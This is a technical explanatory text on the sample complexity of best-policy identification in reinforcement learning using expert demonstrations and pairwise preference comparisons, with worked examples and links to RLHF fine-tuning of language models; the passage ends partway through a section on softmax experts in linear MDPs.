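# Sample complexity of best-policy identification from demonstrations and pairwise preferences

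## The learning problem and its three kinds of data

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step in an environment and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Most of the theory assumes that the agent observes the reward. In many applications nobody can write the reward down as a formula, so people instead supply recordings of someone competent doing the task, judgements about which of two attempts went better, or other such information. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the amount of data a learner needs to return a good answer with high probability. Here the answer is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In best-policy identification (BPI), only the quality of the final policy counts, however badly the learner performed along the way.

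Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, formulated preference-based BPI with demonstration, in which the learner receives expert demonstrations, collects comparisons, and then interacts with the environment without observing rewards. Earlier theory had mostly treated comparisons on their own, either as a fixed dataset or as data requested while the learner acts. Combining the sources can help with a physical robot, because engineers find it hard to turn an informal goal into a correct reward, and a robot that explores from scratch can break something before it has learned anything.

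### Episodes, policies and values

An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) models the environment. Every episode starts in the same state s_1 and lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. At step h the learner sees the current state s_h and picks one of A actions, a_h. The environment then moves to a next state s' with probability p_h(s' | s_h, a_h), which depends only on the step, the current state and the action. Each step has a reward r_h(s_h, a_h) between 0 and 1. A trajectory τ is the list of states and actions in one episode, and its return r(τ) is the sum of its rewards, so it lies between 0 and H. Fixing the starting state is only slightly restrictive, since an extra step at the front can draw a random start.

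A policy π gives, for each step and state, a probability for each action. Its value V_1^π(s_1) is the expected return of an episode played with it. Two equations, named after Richard Bellman, give this value by working backwards from the last step:

Q_h^π(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s' p_h(s' | s, a) V_{h+1}^π(s')

V_h^π(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_h^π(s, a)

with V_{H+1}^π = 0. The quantity Q_h^π(s, a) is the expected return from step h onwards if the learner takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Taking the largest Q over actions, in place of the average, gives the optimal value V*, and a policy that always picks the maximising action achieves it.

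For example, suppose a robot has two states, upright and fallen, and two actions, walk and run, with H = 2. It starts upright. Walking gives a reward of 0.5 and never causes a fall. Running gives a reward of 1, but the robot then falls with probability 0.6. A fallen robot gets no reward and stays down. A fall at the last step can't reduce the total reward, so running is best there and V_2*(upright) = 1, while V_2*(fallen) = 0. At the first step, walking is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and running is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. The optimal policy is to walk and then run, with value 1.5. Always running has value 1.4 and always walking has value 1. The best action in the upright state changes between the two steps, which is why policies need the index h.

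### Finite and linear MDPs

A finite MDP has S states, and the model assumes no relation between them. Data about one state-action pair carries no information about any other, so the learner may have to estimate H × S × A separate transition distributions. Guarantees for finite MDPs therefore grow with S and A. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that S is often exponentially large in practice, and that known lower bounds rule out efficient learning in large state spaces without further structure.

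Linear MDPs have structure of this kind. The learner knows a feature map ψ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, and both rewards and transitions are linear in that vector:

r_h(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀ θ_h and p_h(s' | s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀ μ_h(s')

The d-dimensional vectors θ_h and μ_h(s') are unknown. Substituting both expressions into the first Bellman equation gives

Q_h^π(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀ [θ_h + Σ_s' μ_h(s') V_{h+1}^π(s')]

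The bracket is a vector of d weights that does not depend on s or a, and it determines Q_h^π at every state-action pair. A visit to one pair therefore improves the estimate at every pair with overlapping features, which is how d takes the place of S and A. Jin and colleagues used this property to prove the first guarantee for linear MDPs that requires only polynomial computation and data and no simulator. Their bound on the reward lost while learning over T steps is of order √(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on S or A.

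A finite MDP is the special case d = S × A, with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The robot has four pairs, but three features are enough to describe it because the choice of action makes no difference once the robot has fallen. This reduction requires knowing a suitable ψ in advance. If the environment is only approximately linear, the bound of Jin and colleagues gains a term that grows in proportion to T and that more data cannot remove.

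### What the learner gets to see

The learner has three kinds of data, and none of them contains a reward.

| Data | Who acts | What the learner records | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The expert, with policy π^E | States and actions of whole episodes | N^E trajectories |
| Comparisons | The learner, with one sampling policy π^S | Two trajectories and one bit marking the better | N^RM pairs |
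| Practice episodes | The learner, with a policy it may change each time | States and actions of whole episodes | ι episodes, where ι is the stopping time |

The demonstrations are independent trajectories from one fixed expert policy that the learner does not know. Tiapkin and colleagues assume that this policy's value is within ε_E of the optimum, and they allow the policy to be random. Suppose the robot's expert walks at the first step with probability 0.8, runs otherwise, and always runs at the second step. Its value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.48, which is 0.02 below the optimum, so ε_E is 0.02. The learner can estimate from recordings how often the expert walks, but not how much worse running would have been. It also gets no example of good behaviour in states that the expert never enters.

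Comparisons give information about the reward, but only for trajectories that the sampling policy produces. Practice episodes give information about the transitions. The learner has the most freedom in collecting these episodes, because it can steer towards the parts of the environment where the transitions are most uncertain.

### From returns to preferences

To learn anything from a comparison, the learner needs an assumption about how the answer depends on the hidden reward. The standard one is

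P(τ1 preferred to τ0) = σ(r(τ1) − r(τ0))

where the link function σ is increasing and takes values between 0 and 1. Its most common form is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and the result is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model equal returns give a probability of 0.5. A return difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Equivalently, the difference in returns is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks τ1. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every return changes no answer.

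The curve flattens as the difference grows, so a further change in the reward hardly affects the answers. Tiapkin and colleagues measure this with a constant ζ, which is one over the smallest slope of σ between −H and H. For the sigmoid, ζ equals 2 + e^H + e^(−H), which is about 9.5 when H = 2 and about 22,000 when H = 10.

An annotator in this model compares the outcomes of two episodes, which depend partly on luck. If the robot runs twice and happens to stay upright, the return is 2, while walking and then running returns 1.5. The annotator prefers the lucky run with probability σ(0.5), about 0.62, even though always running is the worse policy. This preference is correct for the two episodes, since the lucky run did go better. But even a learner that knows the reward perfectly must learn from practice episodes how often running ends in a fall before it can rank the two policies.

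The model also assumes that everyone who answers shares a single reward, so that all disagreement is chance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on this assumption. The team trained OpenAI's InstructGPT language models on comparisons by about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so their answers were noisy. The team also split the contractors into five groups and repeatedly trained models on four groups to predict the preferences of the fifth. These models were 69.6% accurate on the group left out and 72.4% accurate on the groups used for training. The small gap suggests that most of the predictable part of these preferences was common to all the groups. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from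 the same instructions.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

A learner that imitates the expert ends up with a policy that resembles the expert's, and the theory needs a measure of that resemblance. Tiapkin and colleagues use the trajectory Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL_traj(π ‖ π') = E_π [ Σ_h KL(π_h(s_h) ‖ π'_h(s_h)) ]

The term inside the sum is the ordinary KL divergence between two distributions over actions, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)). It is zero when p and q are equal, and infinite when p gives positive probability to an action that has probability zero under q. The expectation is over episodes generated by the policy π.

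At the robot's first step, the expert walks with probability 0.8 and runs with probability 0.2, while a hypothetical imitator does each with probability 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the divergence of the expert from the imitator is 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. Swapping the two policies gives 0.223, so the divergence is not symmetric.

Over several steps, the order also matters because each state is weighted by the probability that the first policy reaches it. The expert reaches the fallen state by the second step with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the imitator with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Any disagreement between them in that state therefore has weight 0.12 in KL_traj(expert ‖ imitator) and 0.3 in KL_traj(imitator ‖ expert). The theory uses both directions. Results on imitation bound the divergence of the expert from the imitator, while the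 later training penalises the divergence of the learner's new policy from the imitator.

The trajectory KL divergence is also the ordinary KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is a product of policy probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving only the policy probabilities. The learner can therefore compute the log-ratio of any recorded trajectory under two known policies without a model of the environment.

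### The order of events

Preference-based BPI with demonstrations runs as follows.

1. The learner observes the N^E demonstrations.
2. It chooses a sampling policy π^S in the light of them.
3. It plays π^S to produce N^RM pairs of trajectories, and an annotator marks the better trajectory in each pair.
4. It plays practice episodes, and before each one it may choose a new policy using everything recorded so far.
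5. After episode ι its stopping rule ends the interaction.
6. It returns one policy, whose value under the true reward must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner receives all the comparisons before it starts practicing. Tiapkin and colleagues defend this on practical grounds, since human answers are expensive and slow, and a learner that waited for one after every episode would make little progress. But the learner cannot request comparisons to resolve uncertainty that arises only during practice. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that also starts from reward-free demonstrations, but in every later round chooses two policies and receives a comparison between a trajectory from each. They judge it by regret, the total value it gives up over all the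 rounds, so poor choices along the way do count against it.

Tiapkin and colleagues count only the practice episodes in step 4 toward the sample complexity. The numbers of demonstrations and comparisons are fixed in advance, and the guarantee may hold only if they are large enough. Producing the comparisons takes another 2 × N^RM episodes of play, which the count leaves out. Saying that demonstrations lower the sample complexity therefore means that they reduce the number of practice episodes needed, though the demonstrations and comparisons must still be collected.

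Their own algorithm fits a policy π^BC to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood (behaviour cloning) and uses π^BC as the sampling policy. It also estimates the reward from the comparisons by maximum likelihood. During practice it looks for a policy for which the value under the estimated reward, minus λ times the trajectory KL divergence from π^BC, is high, where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

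### The same steps in language-model training

Tiapkin and colleagues describe this sequence as a simplified version of the procedure for fine-tuning large language models. InstructGPT is the standard example. Ouyang and colleagues first trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. This supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning. Contractors then ranked the model's responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings using a sigmoid of reward differences, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty at each token for moving away from the supervised model.

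*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation by a language model as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete response. The language model is the policy, and the reward is usually zero until the response ends. Each distinct combination of prompt and partial response is a separate state, so the number of states, S, is so large that a guarantee that grows with S has no direct use here.

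The penalty carries over too. In the notation above, the reinforcement-learning step gives the policy π the reward

r̂_h(s, a) − λ log(π_h(a | s) / π_h^BC(a | s))

where r̂ is the estimated reward. Averaged over the episodes that π plays, the logarithms sum to exactly KL_traj(π ‖ π^BC). The per-token penalty in InstructGPT is therefore the trajectory KL penalty of the theory, with the supervised model in the place of π^BC.

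One difference is that the transitions in ordinary text generation are known, because the next state is the current text with the chosen token added. Sampling responses still takes computation, but it isn't needed to learn the transitions, as practice episodes are in an unknown MDP. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes preference-based fine-tuning as a single-step decision problem in which the whole response is one action. It contrasts this with training agents that call tools or browse the web, where what the environment returns is uncertain. Such agents do face unknown transitions, but they usually see only part of the environment's state, whereas the learner in an MDP sees all of it.

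The other difference is how the comparisons are collected. The theory assumes one batch of independent pairs from a single policy. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons that are far from independent. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the comparisons from each prompt together. They could also collect new comparisons on the improved policy and train a new reward model on them. But most of their comparisons came from supervised policies, so in this respect a single batch from the cloned policy is a fair approximation of InstructGPT.

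Language-model training has also grown beyond this sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes learning from preferences as one part of a larger process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When rewards are verifiable, a program can check the result, for example by running tests on generated code, so the learner observes a reward directly and does not need comparisons.

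## What it means to identify a near-optimal policy and stop

The learner does not observe how good its current policy is, so it must decide when to stop from its own data. A best-policy identification (BPI) algorithm therefore has three parts: a sampling rule, a stopping time ι, and a returned policy π̂. The sampling rule picks the policy π^t for episode t using only data recorded before that episode. The decision to stop after episode t may depend only on data from the first t episodes. The returned policy need not be one the learner has played.

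An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if

P( V_1*(s_1) − V_1^π̂(s_1) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

in every MDP of the class under study, for example every finite MDP with S states, A actions and horizon H. The tolerance ε is in units of reward. In the robot example, where the optimal value is 1.5, a tolerance of 0.1 admits the policy that always runs, with value 1.4, while a tolerance of 0.05 rules it out. The failure probability δ refers to the whole learning process. If many learners practised independently in the same environment with δ = 0.05, about one in twenty at most would return a policy outside the tolerance. A policy within the tolerance can still have bad episodes, because its value is an average.

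The condition has to hold in every MDP because otherwise an algorithm could meet it by guessing. For example, an algorithm could always return "walk, then run" without playing any episodes. That policy is optimal for this robot but half a point short of optimal for a robot that never falls.

### Regret, fixed budgets and exact identification

Much of reinforcement learning theory uses cumulative regret, Σ_t [V_1*(s_1) − V_1^{π^t}(s_1)], to evaluate a learner. If a robot that always runs falls short of the optimal value by 0.1 per episode, its regret after 500 episodes is 500 × 0.1 = 50. BPI counts only the number of episodes, 500, and they may be useful for estimating how often running ends in a fall.

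A learner with low regret has mostly played good policies, so one could let it play T episodes and return one of its T policies at random. Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, calculate how many episodes this requires. The average gap between those policies and the optimum shrinks like √(H³SA/T), up to logarithmic factors. By Markov's inequality, the chance of drawing a policy more than ε below the optimum is at most the average gap divided by ε. An average gap of εδ therefore keeps this chance to at most δ, and reaching that gap takes about H³SA/(ε²δ²) episodes. For δ = 0.05, 1/δ² is 400, whereas log(1/δ) is about 3.

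Repetition removes most of this overhead. In the version used in *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026), the learner repeats the whole procedure log₂(2/δ) times, rounded up, and aims each time for only a one-half chance of drawing a good policy. For δ = 0.05, this gives six candidates. The learner then plays each candidate many times, averages its returns, and keeps the one with the highest average. This last step uses observed rewards. A learner with only an estimated reward can average that instead, but any error in the estimate then carries over to the choice.

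In a fixed-budget problem, the number of episodes is set in advance, and the learner is evaluated by its simple regret, which is how far the value of the policy it returns falls short of the optimal value. This setting suits a laboratory that has a robot for only a week. The learner needs no stopping rule, but it may finish without knowing whether its policy is good. BPI instead fixes the accuracy and lets the number of episodes vary, so a learner in an easy environment can stop early.

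Exact identification is BPI with ε = 0, and its cost depends on how close the best policies are to one another. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, give the lower bound

E[ι] ≥ (1/Γ) log(1/(2.4δ))

where Γ measures how much information one episode can provide. To define it, they imagine a game in which the learner chooses how to explore and an opponent chooses an alternative MDP with a different optimal policy. Γ is the largest KL divergence per episode, between the true MDP and the alternative, that the learner can guarantee.

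Suppose the robot's learner knows everything except how often running at the first step causes a fall. The true probability is 0.6, and running would be as good as walking if it were 0.5. The divergence between these two possibilities is about 0.020 per run, so with δ = 0.05 the same argument gives a minimum of 105 episodes on average. If the true probability were 0.51, running would be only 0.01 worse than walking, and the minimum would rise to about 10,600. At exactly 0.5 the two actions tie, and no amount of data can show that neither is slightly better. Kone and Jamieson exclude ties by assuming that the optimal policy is unique. With a tolerance of 0.05, either action is acceptable when the two nearly tie.

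Gaps also affect sample complexity when ε is positive. In one of the finer bounds that Kone and Jamieson review, each state-action pair contributes roughly 1/(max(ε, Δ)² w), where Δ is the value lost by taking that action and w is the probability that exploration reaches the pair. Clearly bad actions therefore take few samples to rule out if they are easy to reach. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and others found in 2022 that no algorithm with low regret can be optimal by this finer measure in every MDP. This is plausible because a low-regret learner avoids actions that look poor, and so takes longer to confirm that they are poor.

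### How a learner knows when to stop

In most stopping rules, the learner computes an upper bound on the optimal value and a lower bound on the value of the policy it would return. The true gap between the two values is at most the difference between these bounds, so the learner can stop once this difference is ε or less.

Suppose again that the learner is unsure only about falls, and that its data put the probability of a fall between 0.45 and 0.75. Running first is then worth between 1.25 and 1.55, while walking first is worth 1.5. If the learner returns "walk, then run", that policy is at most 0.05 worse than the best one. With a tolerance of 0.05 the learner may stop, even though it doesn't know which first action is better. With a tolerance of 0.01 it has to keep practising until the lower end of its interval for the probability of a fall reaches 0.49.

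The guarantee requires bounds that hold at all episodes simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Bounds that each hold with that probability at a single episode are not enough, because the learner checks after every episode and stops the first time the bound looks favourable. It would therefore tend to stop when the bound is wrong. Making the bounds hold simultaneously requires slightly wider intervals, which usually adds logarithmic factors to the result.

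In BPI-UCBVI, the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues, the bound on the gap comes from a recursion much like Bellman's:

G_h(s, a) = min{ H, b_h(s, a) + (1 + 3/H) Σ_s' p̂_h(s' | s, a) G_{h+1}(s', π_{h+1}(s')) }

Here p̂ is the observed frequency of each transition, π is the policy the learner would play next, and b measures statistical uncertainty. If n is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s at step h, one part of b shrinks like 1/√n and another like 1/n. G is a kind of value function with uncertainty in place of reward. It adds up the uncertainty along an episode, and a poorly known state contributes little if the policy rarely reaches it. The learner stops and returns π when G at the starting state is at most ε.

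The learner next plays the policy whose uncertainty it has just measured, so its episodes collect data that reduces the bound. This limits how many episodes it can play before stopping. Until the learner stops, the bound exceeds ε in every episode, so its sum over ι episodes is more than ιε. When ε is small, that sum is also at most of order √(H³SAι), up to logarithmic factors, so ι is at most of order H³SA/ε², again up to logarithmic factors.

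Some algorithms stop by elimination instead. In *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022), Wagenmaker and Jamieson keep a set of candidate policies and use the data to discard those too far from the best, with a tolerance that shrinks each round. The learner stops when the tolerance is small enough or only one policy is left, so it can finish early if the best policy is much better than the rest. In a finite MDP, the method has to list all A^(SH) deterministic policies. The robot has 16, but 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps give more than 10^60.

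### High probability or average

Papers bound the stopping time ι either with probability at least 1 − δ or in expectation. The difference matters because a few very long runs can dominate an average. For example, a learner that stops within 1,000 episodes in 95% of runs and never stops in the rest satisfies a bound of 1,000 episodes with probability 0.95, but its expected stopping time is infinite.

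Zamir and colleagues point out that a high-probability bound on the number of episodes can be turned into a bound on the expected number by halting the learner when it reaches the original bound. If the original guarantee covers accuracy and stopping together, the modified learner is still correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Lower bounds on the expected stopping time therefore also limit what high-probability results can achieve. The cutoff has little practical value, however. The proved bound for BPI-UCBVI contains a constant of more than 10^15, so the learner would never reach the cutoff in practice, and the bound is useful only for showing how the number of episodes grows with S, A, H and 1/ε.

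For some problems the expectation is infinite and no cut-off can help. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies a learner that must find a policy worth at least a threshold μ_0, or answer "none" if no such policy exists. For instance, a hospital may only need to know whether a new treatment plan matches the standard of care, not which plan is best. When the optimal value V* exceeds the threshold, the coefficient of log(1/δ) in the paper's bound on the expected number of episodes is of order H²/(V* − μ_0)². This coefficient does not grow with S or A, because the learner does its final check by playing one candidate policy repeatedly and averaging the returns. The exploration needed to find that candidate still depends on S and A.

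For the robot, this coefficient is about 400 with a threshold of 1.4 and about 40,000 with a threshold of 1.49, ignoring constants. With a threshold of 1.5, exactly the optimal value, the expected stopping time is infinite for every algorithm that meets the guarantee. Li and Cheung credit this result to Degenne and Koolen, who proved it in 2019 using an environment with only one state and one step. When the optimal value equals the threshold, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can move it above the threshold, where the learner must name a policy, or below it, where the learner must answer "none". The data needed to tell two such environments apart grows without bound as they approach each other, which is why the expected stopping time is infinite at the threshold. BPI with a positive ε has no such boundary because neighbouring environments always share an acceptable answer.

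### Adding demonstrations and comparisons

The definitions in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* follow the high-probability convention. In BPI with demonstrations, the learner receives N^E expert trajectories and then plays episodes in which it does observe rewards. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC with sample complexity C(ε, N^E, δ) if

P( V_1*(s_1) − V_1^π̂(s_1) ≤ ε and ι ≤ C(ε, N^E, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Preference-based BPI with demonstrations keeps this inequality. Both values are still defined under the true reward, which the learner no longer observes. The algorithm also includes the choice of the sampling policy π^S.

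C counts only practice episodes and depends on N^E but not on N^RM. The guarantee still requires both N^E and N^RM to be large enough. For finite MDPs, the result of Tiapkin and colleagues requires N^RM to be at least of order ζSA/ε and N^E to be at least of order H²SA/ε, up to logarithmic factors. In linear MDPs, d replaces SA.

Because sample complexity counts only practice, it can be zero for a learner that uses a very large number of demonstrations. Given enough demonstrations from an expert whose value is strictly within ε of optimal, the learner could clone the expert and stop without practising. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs N^E and N^RM alongside C, and some view of what each kind of data costs to collect.

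The conditions are also needed because the stopping rule alone cannot guarantee a near-optimal policy for the true reward. During practice, the learner of Tiapkin and colleagues treats the estimated reward as the true one, and its stopping rule bounds the remaining gap for that estimate, including the penalty for leaving the cloned policy. If the comparisons gave a poor estimate, more practice would only reduce the gap under the wrong reward, and the learner could settle on the wrong policy. The learner also cannot check that the expert is near-optimal, which the theorem assumes to within ε/15. The guarantee for the true reward therefore combines a gap that the learner measures with errors that the theory bounds in advance.

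### How many episodes BPI takes without demonstrations

To judge what demonstrations save, one needs the cost of BPI with observed rewards and no expert. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that for any (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm there is a finite MDP in which

E[ι] ≥ (1/3456) (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ)

The bound holds for ε ≤ H/24 and δ ≤ 1/16 if the horizon is long enough for the learner to reach all the states. With 88 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 20 steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 9,800 episodes.

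The hard MDP works like a multi-armed bandit. The learner starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for up to a third of the episode. It then moves down a tree to a leaf and chooses an action, which leads to either a good state or a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step late in the episode, and the bad state gives none. Each outcome has probability one-half, except that one combination of time, leaf and action raises the probability of reaching the good state by an amount of order ε/H. Because the good state gives reward for about H/3 steps or more, a policy that always misses this combination is 2ε worse than optimal.

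There are about H × S × A combinations of step, state and action, and the learner can test only one per episode. Telling a fair coin from one with a bias of order ε/H takes about (H/ε)² log(1/δ) tosses. Multiplying the number of combinations by the number of tosses gives a lower bound of order H³SA log(1/δ)/ε². One factor of H comes from having to find the right step, so if transitions cannot depend on the step, the lower bound falls to order H²SA log(1/δ)/ε².

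BPI-UCBVI matches the H³ bound up to logarithmic factors, but its theorem covers only ε ≤ 1/S². With 88 states, ε must be below 0.00013, while the return can be as large as 20. Zamir and colleagues calculate that combining the repetition method with a regret-minimising algorithm published in 2025 by Zihan Zhang and others would come within logarithmic factors of the lower bound without requiring a small ε. Their own algorithm is the first whose number of episodes matches the lower bound up to a constant, but only for small ε.

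| Result | Order of the number of episodes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of Domingues and colleagues | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | ε ≤ H/24, δ ≤ 1/16 |
| BPI-UCBVI of Ménard and colleagues | H³SA log(SAH/δ)/ε², times a squared logarithm | ε ≤ 1/S² |
| 2025 regret algorithm with repetition | H³SA log(2/δ) log⁵(eSAH/ε)/ε² + H² log²(2/δ)/ε² | all ε |
| Algorithm of Zamir and colleagues | H³SA log(2/δ)/ε² + H² log²(2/δ)/ε² + H³S³A log⁴(eHSA) log(2/δ) | all ε; matches the lower bound if ε ≤ 1/(S log²(eHSA)) and δ ≥ e^(−SAH) |

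The last term in the bottom row does not depend on ε. It comes from the early episodes, before the estimates are accurate enough for the main analysis to apply, and for large ε it makes the bound worse than the one from 2025. The gain comes from smaller exploration bonuses, which a learner adds to the estimated values of uncertain actions so that it tries them. Earlier algorithms kept these bonuses large enough that the estimated values almost never fell below the true ones. Zamir and colleagues shrink the logarithm in the bonus as visits accumulate, and bound the harm from occasional underestimates.

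Linear MDPs have no bound this tight. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues has regret of order √(d³H³T) over T steps. K episodes contain HK steps, so the average shortfall per episode is about √(d³H⁴/K), which falls to ε after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. Repeating the procedure to reduce the failure probability to δ multiplies this number by a factor of order log(1/δ). *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (Taupin, Jedra and Proutière, 2022) gives a bound of order d(log(1/δ) + d)/(ε + Δ)², where Δ is the smallest gap of a suboptimal action. This bound applies to discounted problems, in which later rewards count for less, and assumes that the learner can query a simulator at any state and action. The paper also extends the algorithm to episodic linear MDPs. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such results commonly replace SA with a measure of structure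 such as d but keep the factor 1/ε².

All these rates are for average return. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study a learner whose objective also accounts for risk, to a degree set by a parameter β. Their lower bound grows exponentially in |β| times the largest return possible in an episode, because rare outcomes can carry great weight in this objective and the learner must see them often enough to estimate them. As β goes to zero, they recover H³SA log(1/δ)/ε².

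The rates also assume that the learner knows which reward to maximize while it explores. Ménard and colleagues study the case where it doesn't, and must learn the transitions well enough to plan for any reward specified later. Their algorithm needs about H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² episodes, and a lower bound of order H²S²A/ε² shows that the second factor of S is unavoidable. A learner that already has its comparisons can explore for one estimated reward instead of preparing for every possible reward.

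## What demonstrations reveal about the expert

The learner can estimate the expert's action probabilities from N^E demonstrations without knowing the reward or the transitions. How much value it loses by following the estimated policy depends largely on whether the expert randomises between actions that differ in value.

### Behaviour cloning as maximum likelihood

Since the transition probabilities are the same under every policy, the policy that makes the recordings most likely is the one that maximises

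Σ_i Σ_h log π_h(a_h^i | s_h^i)

where i runs over the demonstrations. Behaviour cloning fits this policy. In a finite MDP the sum splits into a separate problem for each step and state, and the solution of each is the observed frequency: if the expert chose an action in 6 of 8 recorded visits, the estimate is 6/8.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* adds a term that has the same effect as one imaginary recording of every action in every state. The solution becomes

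π_h^BC(a | s) = (count(s, a) + 1) / (count(s) + A)

where both counts refer to step h. Suppose the demonstrations contain eight visits to a state with four actions, and the expert chose them 6, 2, 0 and 0 times. The cloned probabilities are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. In a state with no recorded visits, every action gets probability 1/A.

The imaginary recordings keep the KL divergence finite. Suppose the expert's true probabilities in this state are 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 and 0. The third action is absent from all eight visits with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%. The raw frequencies then give it probability zero even though the expert sometimes takes it, so the divergence of the expert from the clone is infinite. With the smoothed probabilities, the divergence is 0.7 × log(1.2) + 0.05 × log(0.6), or about 0.10. The algorithm of Tiapkin and colleagues needs a finite value because it later uses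 the clone as its reference policy. Smoothing also makes the clone give probability 1/12 to the fourth action, which the expert never takes, but this probability shrinks as recordings accumulate.

### Why the divergence falls like 1/N

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP, once N^E is at least A, the inequality

KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC) ≤ [6SAH log(2e⁴N^E) log(12H(N^E)²/δ) + 18AH] / N^E

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the divergence is of order SAH/N^E.

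The errors in the estimated probabilities shrink like 1/√N, as statistical errors usually do. The divergence shrinks faster, like 1/N, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small. For example, the robot's expert walks at the first step with probability 0.8. After 100 demonstrations, the estimate of this probability is typically off by √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, which gives a divergence of about 0.04²/(2 × 0.16) = 0.005. After 10,000 demonstrations, the error is 10 times smaller and the divergence is 100 times smaller.

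A rough count also explains the factor SAH. With A actions and n visits to a state, the average divergence there is about (A − 1)/(2n). A state that the expert reaches with probability w gets about wN^E visits, and the trajectory KL divergence gives it weight w. Its contribution is about (A − 1)/(2N^E) whatever w is, because the clone's lower accuracy in rarely visited states is offset by their lower weight. Summing over S states and H steps gives roughly SAH/(2N^E).

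The proof works for more general classes of policies, where no such count is available. It uses the log-ratio log(π^E(a | s)/π^BC(a | s)), whose average over the expert's behaviour is the divergence. The log-ratio's average over the recordings is at most about zero, because the clone fits the recordings at least as well as the expert's policy, apart from a small correction for smoothing. The divergence is therefore at most about the gap between the log-ratio's true average and its sample average. Bernstein's inequality bounds this gap by a term of order √(v/N^E) plus a term of order 1/N^E, where v is the variance of the log-ratio.

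The rate would be 1/√N^E if v stayed constant, but v shrinks as the two policies get closer, because their log-ratio is then near zero for almost every action the expert takes. Tiapkin and colleagues show that v is at most about log(e²/γ) times the divergence D, where γ is the smallest probability the clone may assign. Ignoring logarithms, this gives an inequality of the form D ≤ √(D/N^E) + 1/N^E, so D is at most of order 1/N^E. The argument needs the smoothing because the log-ratio could be arbitrarily large without a positive γ.

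The theorem is informative about how the divergence scales, but its constants are so large that it would be a poor guide to how many demonstrations to collect. With 88 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 20 and δ = 0.05, the proved bound falls below 1 only after about 40 million demonstrations, whereas the rough count falls below 1 after fewer than 4,000.

No other method of estimating the expert could improve the scaling by more than logarithmic factors. For any estimator, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that some expert makes the average divergence at least

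HSA / (128 N^E log(e²/γ))

where γ is now a lower limit on the expert's own action probabilities. The result requires N^E to be at least about 3,800 × HSA. In the hard environment the next state is random and doesn't depend on the action, so a recorded choice in one state carries no information about any other. The proof constructs a large set of policies that differ substantially from one another, and shows that N^E recordings contain too little information to identify which of them produced the data. This lower bound applies to reconstructing the expert's action probabilities. Matching the expert's value can be easier.

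### Softmax experts in linear MDPs

Counting fails when there are so many states that most never appear twice. In a linear MDP, the learner can instead assume that the expert's choices depend on the known features ψ. Tiapkin and colleagues assume a softmax expert:

π_h^E(a | s) = exp(ψ(s, a)ᵀ w_h) / Σ_a' exp(ψ(s, a')ᵀ w_h)

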